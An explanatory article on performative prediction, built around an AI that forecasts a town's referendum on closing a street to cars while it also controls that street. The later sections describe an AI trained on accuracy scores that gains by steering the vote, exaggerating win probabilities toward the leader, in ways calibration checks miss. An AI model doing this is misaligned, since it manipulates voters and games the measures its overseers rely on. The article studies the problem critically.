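# When an AI forecasts a pending vote or verdict: how the forecast can change the decision

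## What does it mean for a forecast to change the decision it predicts?

Forecasts of elections, referendums and committee verdicts differ from weather forecasts in that the people who will produce the outcome can learn of the forecast first and respond to it. A *pending collective decision* is a choice that a group has yet to make by vote or deliberation. A *performative prediction* is a prediction that causally influences the outcome it predicts. Opinion polls and betting odds raised this problem long before AI did, but AI adds to it because the same system may both forecast a group's decision and run what the group is deciding about.

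Suppose a town of 1,000 eligible voters will hold a referendum in six weeks on closing its main street to cars. An AI already controls the traffic signals, the loading hours and the bollards at either end of the street. It can't wait for the result, because the street needs some arrangement tomorrow morning. So it forecasts the vote from past turnout, comments at council meetings and the messages residents send it, arrives at 55% for closure, and uses that figure to choose one. The AI's *interim default* is what it does before the town decides.

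There is a decent case for basing the interim default on the expected verdict. The AI serves the town, and the town has not yet decided what it wants. The AI could act on its own view of what makes a good street, but nobody asked it to. It could leave the street as it is, which is familiar and which an earlier council may have approved, but that also gives one side what it wants for six weeks. The expected verdict is at least an estimate of what the group will endorse. If the estimate is right, shops and bus operators also have to adapt only once.

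This reasoning is weak because it treats the verdict as already fixed, so that the AI only has to detect it. Residents will spend those six weeks using a street the AI has arranged, and some may vote differently because of it.

### Announcing a forecast and acting on it

An *announced forecast* is one that participants in the decision get to see, as when the AI posts its 55% on the town's website. An *acted-on forecast* is one that the AI uses to choose its own conduct before the decision, whether or not anyone sees it, as when the AI keeps the figure to itself and raises the bollards. The same forecast can be both. A resident who finds the street closed on Monday and knows how the AI chooses can work out what it expects.

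Much of the older theory is about announced forecasts. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private predictions from public ones. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), summarises the distinction as being that public predictions can alter the course of events, while private ones have no causal powers. But an unpublished forecast can also alter events if someone acts on it, for example by moving bollards.

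In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, the philosophers King and Mertens (2023) give an account that covers both cases. They argue that a prediction has an effect only after a person or machine treats it as credible and then employs it, meaning relies on it for something. Publishing a prediction is one way of employing it. A teacher employs a prediction about a pupil by setting harder exercises, and a police captain employs one about crime by sending a patrol. The process from forecast to action can also be fully automatic.

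A *self-fulfilling forecast* makes the outcome it predicts more likely, and a *self-defeating forecast* makes that outcome less likely. Medical examples show that a forecast can have either effect without being announced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The paper contrasts these with models that flag patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. The flag prompts follow-up care, which keeps the patient out of hospital, so the prediction turns out wrong.

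Votes are more complicated, because a forecast can be right about the winner and wrong about the share. Suppose 600 residents vote, and 310 of them (52%) would have supported closure without a forecast. The AI announces a forecast of 55%, and 50 opponents switch sides in response, so closure gets 360 votes (60%). The forecast increased the predicted winner's margin, but it missed the share by more than it would have if nobody had seen it. If only 290 residents (48%) would have supported closure without the forecast, the same 50 switches would give it 340 votes, and closure would win instead of losing.

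King and Mertens call a self-fulfilling prophecy of this last kind "transformative", because the predicted outcome would not have occurred without it. In their "operative" kind, the prediction also causes the outcome, but something else would have caused it otherwise. For example, the campaign for closure might use a favourable forecast to raise money and win as a result, when without the forecast it would have worried about losing, canvassed harder and won anyway. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing how the vote would have gone without the forecast, which usually nobody knows.

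A forecast can influence a collective decision in three ways. First, it can change what participants think. A resident with no firm view may learn that most of her neighbours favour closure and conclude that they probably have good reasons. Second, it can change who takes part, because an opponent of closure may decide that the vote is lost and stay at home. Third, it can change what the council puts to the vote. If councillors expect full closure to fail, they may offer a weekend closure instead.

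Each of these routes can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. The economist Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people who trust a prophecy may neglect the work needed to bring it about, or may grow confident and redouble their efforts. A campaign that expects to win may likewise relax or work harder. Acting on a forecast can also shift the vote in either direction. Six weeks of a quiet street might win over doubters, or six weeks of lost trade might send shopkeepers to the polls in opposition.

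In some group decisions, a forecast can also influence how someone interprets the result. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed and therefore marks an adequate essay generously, although the pupil has done nothing different. There is little room for this when ballots are counted, but a good deal when a committee decides by "the sense of the meeting", especially if the AI that forecast agreement also writes the summary of what the members agreed.

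### From Morgenstern to machine learning

In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He compared forecasting to Sherlock Holmes's pursuit of Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. A real economy involves many more people, which makes the chain of guesses and counter-guesses longer.

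In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, von Mises also describes how a business forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If people hear in May that a boom will last until a crash in December, they try to sell before December, and their selling ends the boom early.

Morgenstern was right that forecasts provoke reactions, but those reactions don't have to work against the forecast. Moriarty gains by proving Holmes's guess wrong, and an investor gains by selling ahead of a predicted crash, but most voters in the town gain nothing by proving the AI wrong. Some will want to join the predicted winner, some will want to resist, and many won't care. Herbert Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, argued in 1954 that a published forecast can in principle come true even if people react to it.

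In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false definition come true. His best-known illustration is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound but rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions of its return. He warned that self-fulfilling prophecies lead to a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right. He mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

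Merton's main concern was racial discrimination, and his account of it is close to what this article calls an acted-on forecast. White trade unionists expected Black workers to break strikes, so they kept them out of the unions. Many of those workers were also shut out of most other jobs and had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. Merton's evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking was that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions began to admit Black members.

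The requirement that the belief start out false fits a solvent bank better than a referendum. Six weeks before the vote, with many residents undecided, the result may not yet be settled, so a forecast of it can't yet be false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by including beliefs that are "false or arbitrary" and asking whether a different belief would have produced a correspondingly different reality. For the town, the test is whether closure would have lost if the AI had forecast 45% and kept the bollards down. If closure would have won anyway, the forecast only matched existing opinion.

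Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning in 2020, in *Performative Prediction* (revised 2021). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something rather than describes something. *Performative Prediction* starts from predictions that support decisions. For example, a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even if the applicant never sees the estimate. In the paper's formal framework, a model is evaluated on the data that its own use produces.

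That framework deals mostly with separate predictions about many individuals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the older work in economics dealt with one central forecast of an aggregate. A published referendum forecast is closer to the older kind, because every resident sees the same number and it predicts how they will vote as a group.

### Information and publicity

A forecast influences people partly through what they learn from it. A resident who could live with either arrangement, but wants to stay on good terms with the neighbours, would find it useful to know that most of them want the cars gone. If there are three designs on the ballot, a voter might abandon a favourite that has no chance and support whichever of the two leading designs they prefer, a form of *strategic voting*. These voters are responding to a fact about other people, and a more accurate forecast helps them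 respond better.

A forecast can also influence a decision through publicity alone. It then matters because everyone has heard it and expects everyone else to act on it, and a different number announced with the same authority would have worked just as well. Lenel, Köster and Fritsche (2020), in *Futures Past*, see something like this in economic forecasting. Forecasters failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis, yet the public stayed interested in their forecasts. The editors infer that people value forecasts not only for accuracy but also for help in settling on a shared expectation and acting despite uncertainty. They also note that money, goods and technology don't change just because expectations do. In the town's case, a forecast would not change how much diverted traffic the side streets can carry.

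To separate the two kinds of influence, one would hold residents' opinions fixed and change the published figure. Biggs cites a similar experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, in which listeners were more likely to download a song from a website if they believed it was popular with other users. Biggs thinks such experiments understate the effect, because it is hard to make people hold a planted belief firmly. But the effect may be weaker in a vote, because residents will have to live with the street they choose, whereas a download commits the listener to very little.

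How many people hear and believe a forecast depends on who makes it. In van Basshuysen's terms (*Performative Power in Science*), a prediction of a bank failure has little performative power if few people hear it and few of those believe it. King and Mertens add that people grant credibility for many reasons besides evidence, including reputation, deference, the example of others and the mere availability of a prediction. The town's AI could easily gain credibility in all of these ways. Residents may trust its forecast because the traffic lights work, which isn't evidence that it can predict their votes.

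Influencing a vote is not wrong in itself, and canvassers do it openly as their job. Biggs uses driving on the left in Britain to illustrate a harmless class of self-sustaining beliefs. Each driver keeps left because the others do, and every driver understands this. Depositors in a bank run, however, do not understand that their own withdrawals are causing the bank to fail. A forecast's influence on a vote becomes more troubling the more it resembles the bank run. Residents might, for example, take a 60% result as proof that the AI had detected the town's will, when its announcement had produced part of that majority.

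Such mistakes are hard to catch. King and Mertens argue that a self-fulfilling prophecy gives neither people nor machines an error signal, because the prediction came true, and that this makes it difficult to hold anyone to account for the outcome. A self-defeating forecast is at least visibly wrong. The worst case is *steering*, or choosing a forecast for the outcome it brings about. Voters then respond to the forecaster's preference, believing it to be information about one another. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that performative systems place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers, and that research on the ethics of algorithms has so far given them little attention.

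People disagree about whether forecasters should try to remove their influence or use it. Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions distinguished by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. The "appraisal" view accepts that performativity can be good, while the "mitigation" view would have modellers anticipate people's responses and adjust for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape a model until it loses credibility and the second may sacrifice real benefits. The appraisal view has an additional problem when the forecast is about a pending vote. A hospital can welcome the influence of its readmission model because patients and doctors both want fewer readmissions. But the town is voting on whether a closed street is better than an open one, so the AI could not defend its influence by pointing to a good result without taking a side.

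## Can a published forecast of a vote be correct?

It seems hard to publish a correct forecast of a vote when the forecast itself influences the vote. Suppose the town's AI predicts, before publishing anything, that 52% of voters will support closing the main street. It publishes 52%, some residents react, and closure gets 52.6%. The AI could allow for the reaction and publish 52.6% instead, but then residents would react to that figure and the result would move again. Because of this regress, Morgenstern thought that public forecasts must fail.

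Two papers disputed this view in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used the example of a commodity's price. Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, used elections in which voters respond to the forecast. Some voters shift towards the side forecast to win, a *bandwagon effect*, and others towards the side forecast to lose, an *underdog effect*. Both papers concluded that if the result depends on the published figure without sudden jumps, at least one figure equals the result it produces.

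### The argument from continuity

The *response function* is the rule that gives the actual result for each forecast that could be published. Let p be the percentage the AI announces for closure and V the percentage closure then gets. Suppose the town has a mild bandwagon effect:

V = 52 + 0.3(p − 50)

Suppose closure would get 52% of the vote with no forecast. Publishing a forecast of 50% changes nothing, and each point above 50 adds 0.3 points (an invented number) to closure's vote. If the AI publishes 52%, closure gets 52.6%, so the forecast is slightly off. For a published forecast of p percent, closure's vote is V = 37 + 0.3p. The forecast is correct when V equals p, which gives 0.7p = 37, or a forecast of about 52.9%.

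With an underdog effect of the same size, the sign changes:

V = 52 − 0.3(p − 50)

If publishing a forecast p produces the result V = 67 − 0.3p, then publishing 52 yields 51.4. Setting V equal to p gives 1.3p = 67, so the correct forecast is about 51.5. A forecast that equals the result it produces once published is a *self-consistent forecast*, or mathematically, a fixed point of the response function.

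The response can also be a curve. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the general argument with a pencil and a square. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the result, both from 0 to 100, and the two are equal along the diagonal. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the result can't be less than 0, so the response curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100 and the result can't be more than 100, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. Any curve drawn from one edge to the other, inside the square and without lifting the pencil, must therefore meet the diagonal. The forecast at that point is self-consistent because it equals the result.

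This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and it amounts to the intermediate value theorem from school calculus. The general theorem covers forecasts made up of several numbers, such as the vote shares for three street designs.

The same picture can show who wins. In both examples, closure gets 52% when the AI announces an even split, so the curve is above the diagonal at 50. It has to meet the diagonal somewhere between 50 and 100, so closure wins in at least one self-consistent forecast, as it would have without a forecast. But a correct forecast still changes the count, adding about five votes for closure out of 600 in the bandwagon example.

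Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called it a "tempting mistake" to think the forecaster reaches the right figure by correcting the forecast repeatedly until the corrections die out, which is how the philosopher Roger Buck had understood the theorem in 1963. The table shows what happens when the AI starts from 52 and, before publishing anything, repeatedly replaces its forecast with the result that forecast would produce. The last column has a much stronger underdog effect, in which every extra point in the forecast lowers the vote for closure by 1.5 points.

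| | Bandwagon, 0.3 | Underdog, 0.3 | Underdog, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| First correction | 52.60 | 51.40 | 49.00 |
| Second correction | 52.78 | 51.58 | 53.50 |
| Third correction | 52.83 | 51.53 | 46.75 |
| Self-consistent forecast | 52.86 | 51.54 | 50.80 |

With the strong underdog effect, each correction overshoots 50.8 by more than the last. A published forecast of 50.8 would still be correct, and an AI that knew the formula could solve for that number and publish it once.

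### No correct forecast, or several

The argument fails if the response curve can jump over the diagonal. Suppose that 288 of the 600 voters firmly support closure and 288 firmly oppose it. The other 24 support it unless the AI forecasts that it will win, in which case they vote against it. Closure then gets 312 votes (52%) if the AI forecasts 50% or less, and 288 votes (48%) if it forecasts more. No published figure is correct, and every forecast except a tie also gets the winner wrong. If the AI kept its forecast private, closure would get 52%, and the AI could forecast that exactly.

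The 24 might dislike lopsided results, or they might enjoy proving the AI wrong. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, calls a reaction "vicious" when people aim to falsify the prediction. Four per cent of voters can change the winner here because the town is evenly divided. If firm supporters had outnumbered firm opponents by 100, the same 24 people could not have done so. Picking the announced figure at random would not make any single announcement correct, though Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can be right on average even when responses change abruptly as the forecast changes.

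More than one forecast can be correct when some voters want to back the winner. Suppose that in a referendum on closure, 240 voters firmly support it, 240 firmly oppose it, and 120 want to be on the winning side. If the AI forecasts less than 50% support, the 120 vote against closure and it gets 40%. If the AI forecasts 50% or more, they vote in favour and closure gets 60%. Forecasts of 40% and 60% would both be correct, so the AI decides the referendum by choosing which one to publish.

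More than one forecast can be correct even without a jump in the response curve. Suppose the 120 joiners switch one after another as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%, instead of all at 50%. The curve is now practically continuous, and it meets the diagonal, where the vote equals the forecast, at 40%, 50% and 60%. The 50% forecast is fragile, because announcing 51% would produce a vote of 52%, whereas small errors around 40% or 60% would not change the result.

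Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Bank depositors in a panic are trackers, and drivers who pick the road they expect others to avoid are hermits. In the extreme case where everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, any forecast along a continuum would be correct if published. A correct private forecast may then be impossible, because nothing settles what people will do until someone gives them an expectation to share.

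Full belief is a demanding condition, as another of Palacio-Vera's examples shows. A forecaster announces that seven-eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever share it announces. The public forecast is false, but the forecaster can privately predict the correct share, seven-sixteenths. An AI in this position could have an excellent record of private predictions while misleading everyone who read its announcements.

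In most referendums, many voters have made up their minds and few would back either side just to be with the majority, so two correct forecasts are unlikely to differ by 20 points on a question like the one about the main street. Such a gap is easier to imagine in a contest among several little-known candidates, where supporters mainly want to know which one the others will unite behind.

### What the announcement says

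If the AI announces only a winner instead of a percentage, there may be no correct announcement even when a correct percentage exists. With the mild underdog effect, for which 51.5% is self-consistent, either announcement can make itself false. If the AI posts "Closure will win" and residents take this to mean a comfortable win of about 60%, the formula gives 52 − 0.3 × 10, so closure gets 49% and loses. If the AI posts "Closure will lose" and residents imagine 40%, closure gets 55% and wins.

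The percentage works better because the forecaster can adjust it in small steps until it matches the reaction. A bare verdict has only two values, and each provokes too large a reaction. In this example, it also omits that the vote will be close, information that would have kept the reaction small.

Forecasting a range can help for similar reasons. With the same underdog effect, a forecast of "between 51% and 52%" comes true if residents treat it as roughly 51.5%. But residents might learn little that they want to know from a range wide enough to include both a win and a loss.

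In 1973 the philosopher George Romanos proposed that a prediction is "reflexive" when the way someone formulates and disseminates it helps to make it true or false. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, asked how far a forecaster could control a prediction's effect through its phrasing, timing and medium, and whether a national leader could carry out a policy just by making the right prediction at the right moment. If a forecast's effect depends on these choices, the town has no single response function for "55%". The function for a notice on the council website could differ from the one for a message sent to every phone on the morning of the vote.

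### Is the response really continuous?

The theorem's conditions have attracted more criticism than its logic. A vote share meets the requirement that the variable have limits, because it lies between 0% and 100%, but the continuity requirement is harder to satisfy. Harel, following the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert, considers a town with ten voters and two candidates. If everyone votes, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, so a forecast of 62.4% must be wrong. Barrow (1998), in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Barrow was answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who thought that this complaint missed the point about self-consistent prediction.

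Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, also argued that Simon had misapplied the theorem. According to Harel, one of their reasons was that forecasters round their figures and voters read them as round figures anyway. Simon replied in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

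With the mild underdog effect, an AI that publishes only whole percentages can't be exactly right in the town. A forecast of 51% produces a vote of 51.7%, which rounds to 52%, and a forecast of 52% produces 51.4%, which rounds to 51%. No other whole number works either. But the AI's best forecast, 52%, misses by only 0.6 points and has the right winner. If the AI publishes one decimal place, it can correctly forecast 51.5%, which is 309 of 600 votes. The critics are right that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to votes, but in a large electorate the error from counting whole votes and rounding percentages is usually small.

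With bandwagon effects, a correct forecast exists even without continuity. Suppose the AI uses only whole percentages, and a higher forecast never lowers the vote for closure. If we start with a forecast of 0 and repeatedly replace it with the rounded result it would produce, the forecast never falls. Since it can't exceed 100, it must eventually stop rising, and the figure where it stops is correct. The AI can be left with no correct figure only if a higher forecast would sometimes lower the vote for closure.

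A more serious problem arises when many people react at the same number. The sociologist Richard Henshel pointed to shops that charge $39.99 because many customers refuse to pay $40. Demand drops suddenly at $40, so a theory that assumes a smooth curve will be wrong there. In a referendum, the obvious number is 50%, since it separates winning from losing. Headlines and a campaign's decision to spend its last money may both change completely between a forecast of 49.9% and one of 50.1%. A sudden jump in how people react is therefore most likely when the vote is close, which is also when a few extra votes matter most.

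Henshel suggested that Grunberg and Modigliani might have proved a flawless theorem that applies to no cases. Grunberg (1986) disagreed in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintaining that for most self-defeating public predictions of social events, at least one correct prediction exists in principle. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the 1954 question to markets with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

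### Can the forecaster find the right figure?

An AI can use a self-consistent forecast only if it can find one. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that correct private prediction was possible, and acknowledged how much depended on this assumption. They argued that anyone who can make a correct private prediction must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and can therefore also work out how people would react to a public forecast.

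That step is doubtful for a referendum. A survey of how residents intend to vote may be enough for a good private forecast, but it doesn't show how they would vote after learning that closure was ahead. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct figure depends on it. If residents' doubts halved the bandwagon effect in the town, the self-consistent forecast would fall from 52.9% to 52.4%.

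An error of that size hardly matters, but small errors grow when the bandwagon effect is strong. If closure's vote share is V = 52 + b(p − 50), where p is the published forecast and b is below 1, the self-consistent forecast is 50 + 2/(1 − b). This is 60% when b is 0.8 and 70% when b is 0.9. If b is actually 0.9 but the AI believes it is 0.8, the AI publishes 60% and closure gets 61%. Had the AI published its private estimate of 52%, closure would have got 53.8%. The 60% forecast would look better when compared with the result, because it missed by 1 point instead of 1.8, but it also gave closure about seven more points of the vote.

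The economist Bruno Frey, whom Harel quotes, doubts that anyone can know the response function in full, because people invent new ways to react. Frey says that even a "Master Algorithm" could not foresee a truly innovative reaction. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that, given existing technology, an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days. The announcement prompts an engineer to invent a way of stopping the asteroid. In the town, shopkeepers who read that closure is likely might invent a new delivery scheme and persuade half of the undecided voters.

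Harel concedes that people can also be creative without a forecast, so this is partly a problem for private predictions too. But a forecast of an unwelcome result gives people a reason to look for ways to prevent it. The objection probably matters less in the last days of a campaign, when people have little time to invent anything.

According to Palacio-Vera, a forecaster doesn't always need to know how many people believe the forecast. If a group contains a significant share of hermits, and its members revise their expectations after each forecast error, its behaviour settles at a level that doesn't depend on what they originally expected. A forecaster who announces that level will eventually be right. This suits commuters, who choose a road every morning. But the town votes only once, so neither its residents nor the AI can learn from earlier results how people respond to the forecast.

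### Is the adjusted figure still an honest forecast?

In the bandwagon example, the AI believes that 52% would support closure if it said nothing, but it publishes 52.9%. This is honest because the AI expects 52.9% support if it publishes that figure. If it published 52%, it would expect its forecast to be wrong.

Many residents may still misread the adjusted figure, 52.9%, as the share of their neighbours who already favour closure, but it includes people who will favour closure because they read the number. The AI could try to prevent this by publishing both figures and explaining the difference. Residents would then react to the explanation too, so the AI would have to work out a new response function for the longer message.

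Øfsti and Østerberg objected to the whole approach. They thought Simon's proof relied mainly on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics. They also rejected any framework that treats people's reactions to knowledge about their own society as a marginal irregularity. Residents who read a forecast and then talk about it, change their minds or organise a meeting are doing what a referendum campaign is for. To publish a forecast that stays correct after residents react to it, an AI has to predict that activity and treat it as a correction term in its calculation.

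Honesty also doesn't determine which forecast the AI should publish when several are correct. If 40% and 60% are both self-consistent, the AI can sincerely announce either one, and the count will match it. It might choose the figure closer to the result that would have occurred without an announcement. But if 120 voters are waiting to find out which side will win, that result depends on what they would have guessed on their own, and they may not have guessed yet.

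## What does an AI scored on accuracy do when its forecasts move votes?

An AI trained to be accurate may not publish a self-consistent forecast, even when exactly one exists. Developers commonly train forecasting systems by comparing each forecast with what happened and rewarding small errors. If a forecast can change what happens, the AI can reduce its errors either by estimating the result better or by making the result easier to predict.

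This is easiest to see with a *win probability*, a forecast of the chance that a side wins. It differs from a forecast of vote share: a side forecast to get 52.5% of the vote might have an 80% chance of winning. Developers often score win probabilities by squared error, also called the Brier score. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the score is the square of the difference between the result and the forecast. If the AI gives closure of the main street a 60% chance of winning, its score is 0.16 if closure wins and 0.36 if it loses.

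Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest probabilities get the best score on average, provided the forecast does not affect the event. If closure has a 60% chance of winning, a forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% has a higher expected error of 0.40, because its error is 0 if closure wins and 1 if it loses.

### When exaggeration pays

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, drops the proviso that the forecast has no effect. In Chan's "drift" model, publishing a forecast pulls the true chance towards it:

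new chance = w × forecast + (1 − w) × unaffected chance

Here w is the weight of the forecast, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (complete influence). Suppose closure would have a 60% chance without the forecast, and w is 0.5. If the AI reports 60%, the chance stays at 60% and the expected error is 0.24. If it reports 100%, the chance rises to 80% and the expected error falls to 0.20. The AI therefore gets a better score by reporting 100%, even though that forecast is 20 points too high.

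The score does not depend on which side wins. If closure had a 45% chance without a forecast, the best-scoring forecast would be 0%, which would cut that chance to 22.5%. In this model, the AI helps whichever side is already ahead, because that side is easier to turn into a near-certain winner.

In a close vote, a forecast can have a weight as large as 0.5 by swaying only a few voters. Suppose the AI's estimates of the vote share for closure have a standard deviation of three points. A 60% chance of winning then corresponds to an expected share of about 50.8%, and an 80% chance to about 52.5%, a difference of about 11 of the town's 600 voters.

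With less influence, the reward for exaggerating shrinks quickly. The table applies Chan's formula to an unaffected chance of 60%.

| Weight of the forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.2400 |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.2399 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.2393 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.2320 |
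| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.2000 |

At a weight of 0.2, the AI gains only 0.0007 by reporting 63.3% instead of 60%. Because single votes are so unpredictable, it would need results from roughly 240,000 votes with each forecast to detect that gain with reasonable confidence. At a weight of 0.5, it would need about 400 votes with each. An AI that learns only by trial and error is therefore unlikely to discover a weak influence, but one that can reason about how voters respond would not need the trials.

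The best-scoring forecast can also be too cautious. In Chan's "reversion" model, an extreme forecast pulls the chance back towards 50%, for example because supporters of a sure winner stay at home. If the chance would be 60% without a forecast, the self-consistent forecast is about 59.6%, but the best-scoring one is about 59.0%. Someone who doesn't know how voters respond can't tell which way the AI's forecasts are biased, and so can't simply correct for the bias.

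### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

The framework of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues concerns models that make many predictions, so suppose the AI forecasts street referendums in hundreds of towns. It uses one rule to turn past turnout, council comments and residents' messages into a win probability for each referendum. The *distribution map* gives the votes and other data that would result from each rule the AI could use. A rule's *performative risk* is its average error on the votes that its own forecasts have influenced.

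A forecasting rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule would have had a lower error on the votes held under it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would have a lower error when each is scored on the votes held under its own forecasts. In the drift example with a weight of 0.5, reporting 60% is stable and reporting 100% is optimal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data a stable rule generates never give a reason to change it. They also divide performative risk into a part that reflects learning and a part that reflects steering. Suppose the AI in the drift example switches its forecast from 60% to 100%. If the forecast didn't affect the vote, the AI's expected error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. Its effect on the vote lowers that error by 0.20, to 0.20. The AI has become worse at predicting the town as it was, so its better score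 comes entirely from steering.

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest results, deploying it and repeating the process. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a biased coin to show the effect, and their example also fits the towns. Suppose closure has a 60% chance if the AI forecasts 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. The AI starts by forecasting 60% and finds that closure wins in 62% of towns. It retrains and forecasts 62%, and closure wins in 62.4%. The forecast and the chance both settle at 62.5%, where further retraining changes nothing. Retraining doesn't reach the best-scoring forecast, which is 66.7% and would produce a chance of 63.3%.

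Each round of retraining in this example closes four-fifths of the remaining gap. In general, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curve bends upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of that curve. In the example, the condition means that raising the forecast by one point must change the chance of closure by less than a point. If the chance changes by more, retraining can overshoot further each time, as the repeated corrections did with the strong underdog effect.

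The condition also rules out sudden jumps in people's responses. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that even without this condition, a developer can achieve a form of stability by choosing at random among several models, however people respond. But the number of models the developer must deploy grows roughly with the number of adjustable parameters. This might be practical for a small statistical model, but a language model has billions of parameters. The proof also assumes that the error function is convex, which essentially means it has a single valley, and the error functions of neural networks generally aren't convex.

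An optimal rule is usually harder to find than a stable one because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, finding it requires exploring the whole distribution map. For referendums, this would mean publishing different forecasts to different electorates and recording how each one responded. Ordinary retraining doesn't include such experiments. When forecasts have only weak influence and the error curve bends sharply, stable and optimal rules are close together, so searching for the optimal one would improve little.

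### Calibrated forecasts can be useless

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that calibrated randomised forecasts are possible, and an AI can always find them efficiently. The proof turns a method for forecasting a long series of events into a rule for forecasting new ones.

After each vote, the AI records how far the outcome was above or below its forecast. Before the next vote, it considers possible forecasts and, for each one, adds up its past errors in similar situations, giving more weight to those it made with forecasts close to that figure. It chooses a figure at which the total is zero. If the total is still positive at 100%, it forecasts 100%, and if it is still negative at 0%, it forecasts 0%. At the end, the AI keeps all the rules it used along the way and picks one at random for each new vote.

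This works whatever the voters do, because the AI can correct its errors without identifying their cause. The calibration error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes. The town's single referendum can benefit only if the AI has already learned from many similar votes.

But calibrated forecasts can be completely uninformative, as Perdomo shows with an extreme case. Suppose closure's chance of winning is always one point above a forecast of 50% or less and one point below any higher forecast. Then no single forecast is correct. If the AI forecasts 50%, the chance is 51%, and if it forecasts 51%, the chance is 50%.

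The AI can instead toss a coin and announce either 50% or a very slightly higher figure. Closure wins about 51% of the time after the first announcement and about 49% after the second, so the forecasts are right on average and almost perfectly calibrated. But their squared error is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50% for a fair coin, and no forecast in this example has a larger error.

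Closure wins 99% of the time if the AI announces a 100% chance of it, and loses 99% of the time if the AI announces 0%. The expected error is 0.01 in both cases, so the AI is most accurate when it announces either outcome as certain. Its forecasts are also calibrated to within one percentage point, so a calibration check would not reveal that the AI had decided nearly all of these votes.

Perdomo concludes that good prediction requires steering when forecasts affect outcomes. Steering is sensible for a school that predicts which pupils will drop out, because everyone wants more of them to graduate. In a referendum, it would mean that the AI picks the winner. A forecaster that tosses a coin gives voters no useful information, but at least it doesn't decide the referendum for them.

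### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count only self-consistent forecasts as honest. They prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the public can respond to forecasts in a way that allows exactly one self-consistent forecast but gives a different forecast a higher score. For a response drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

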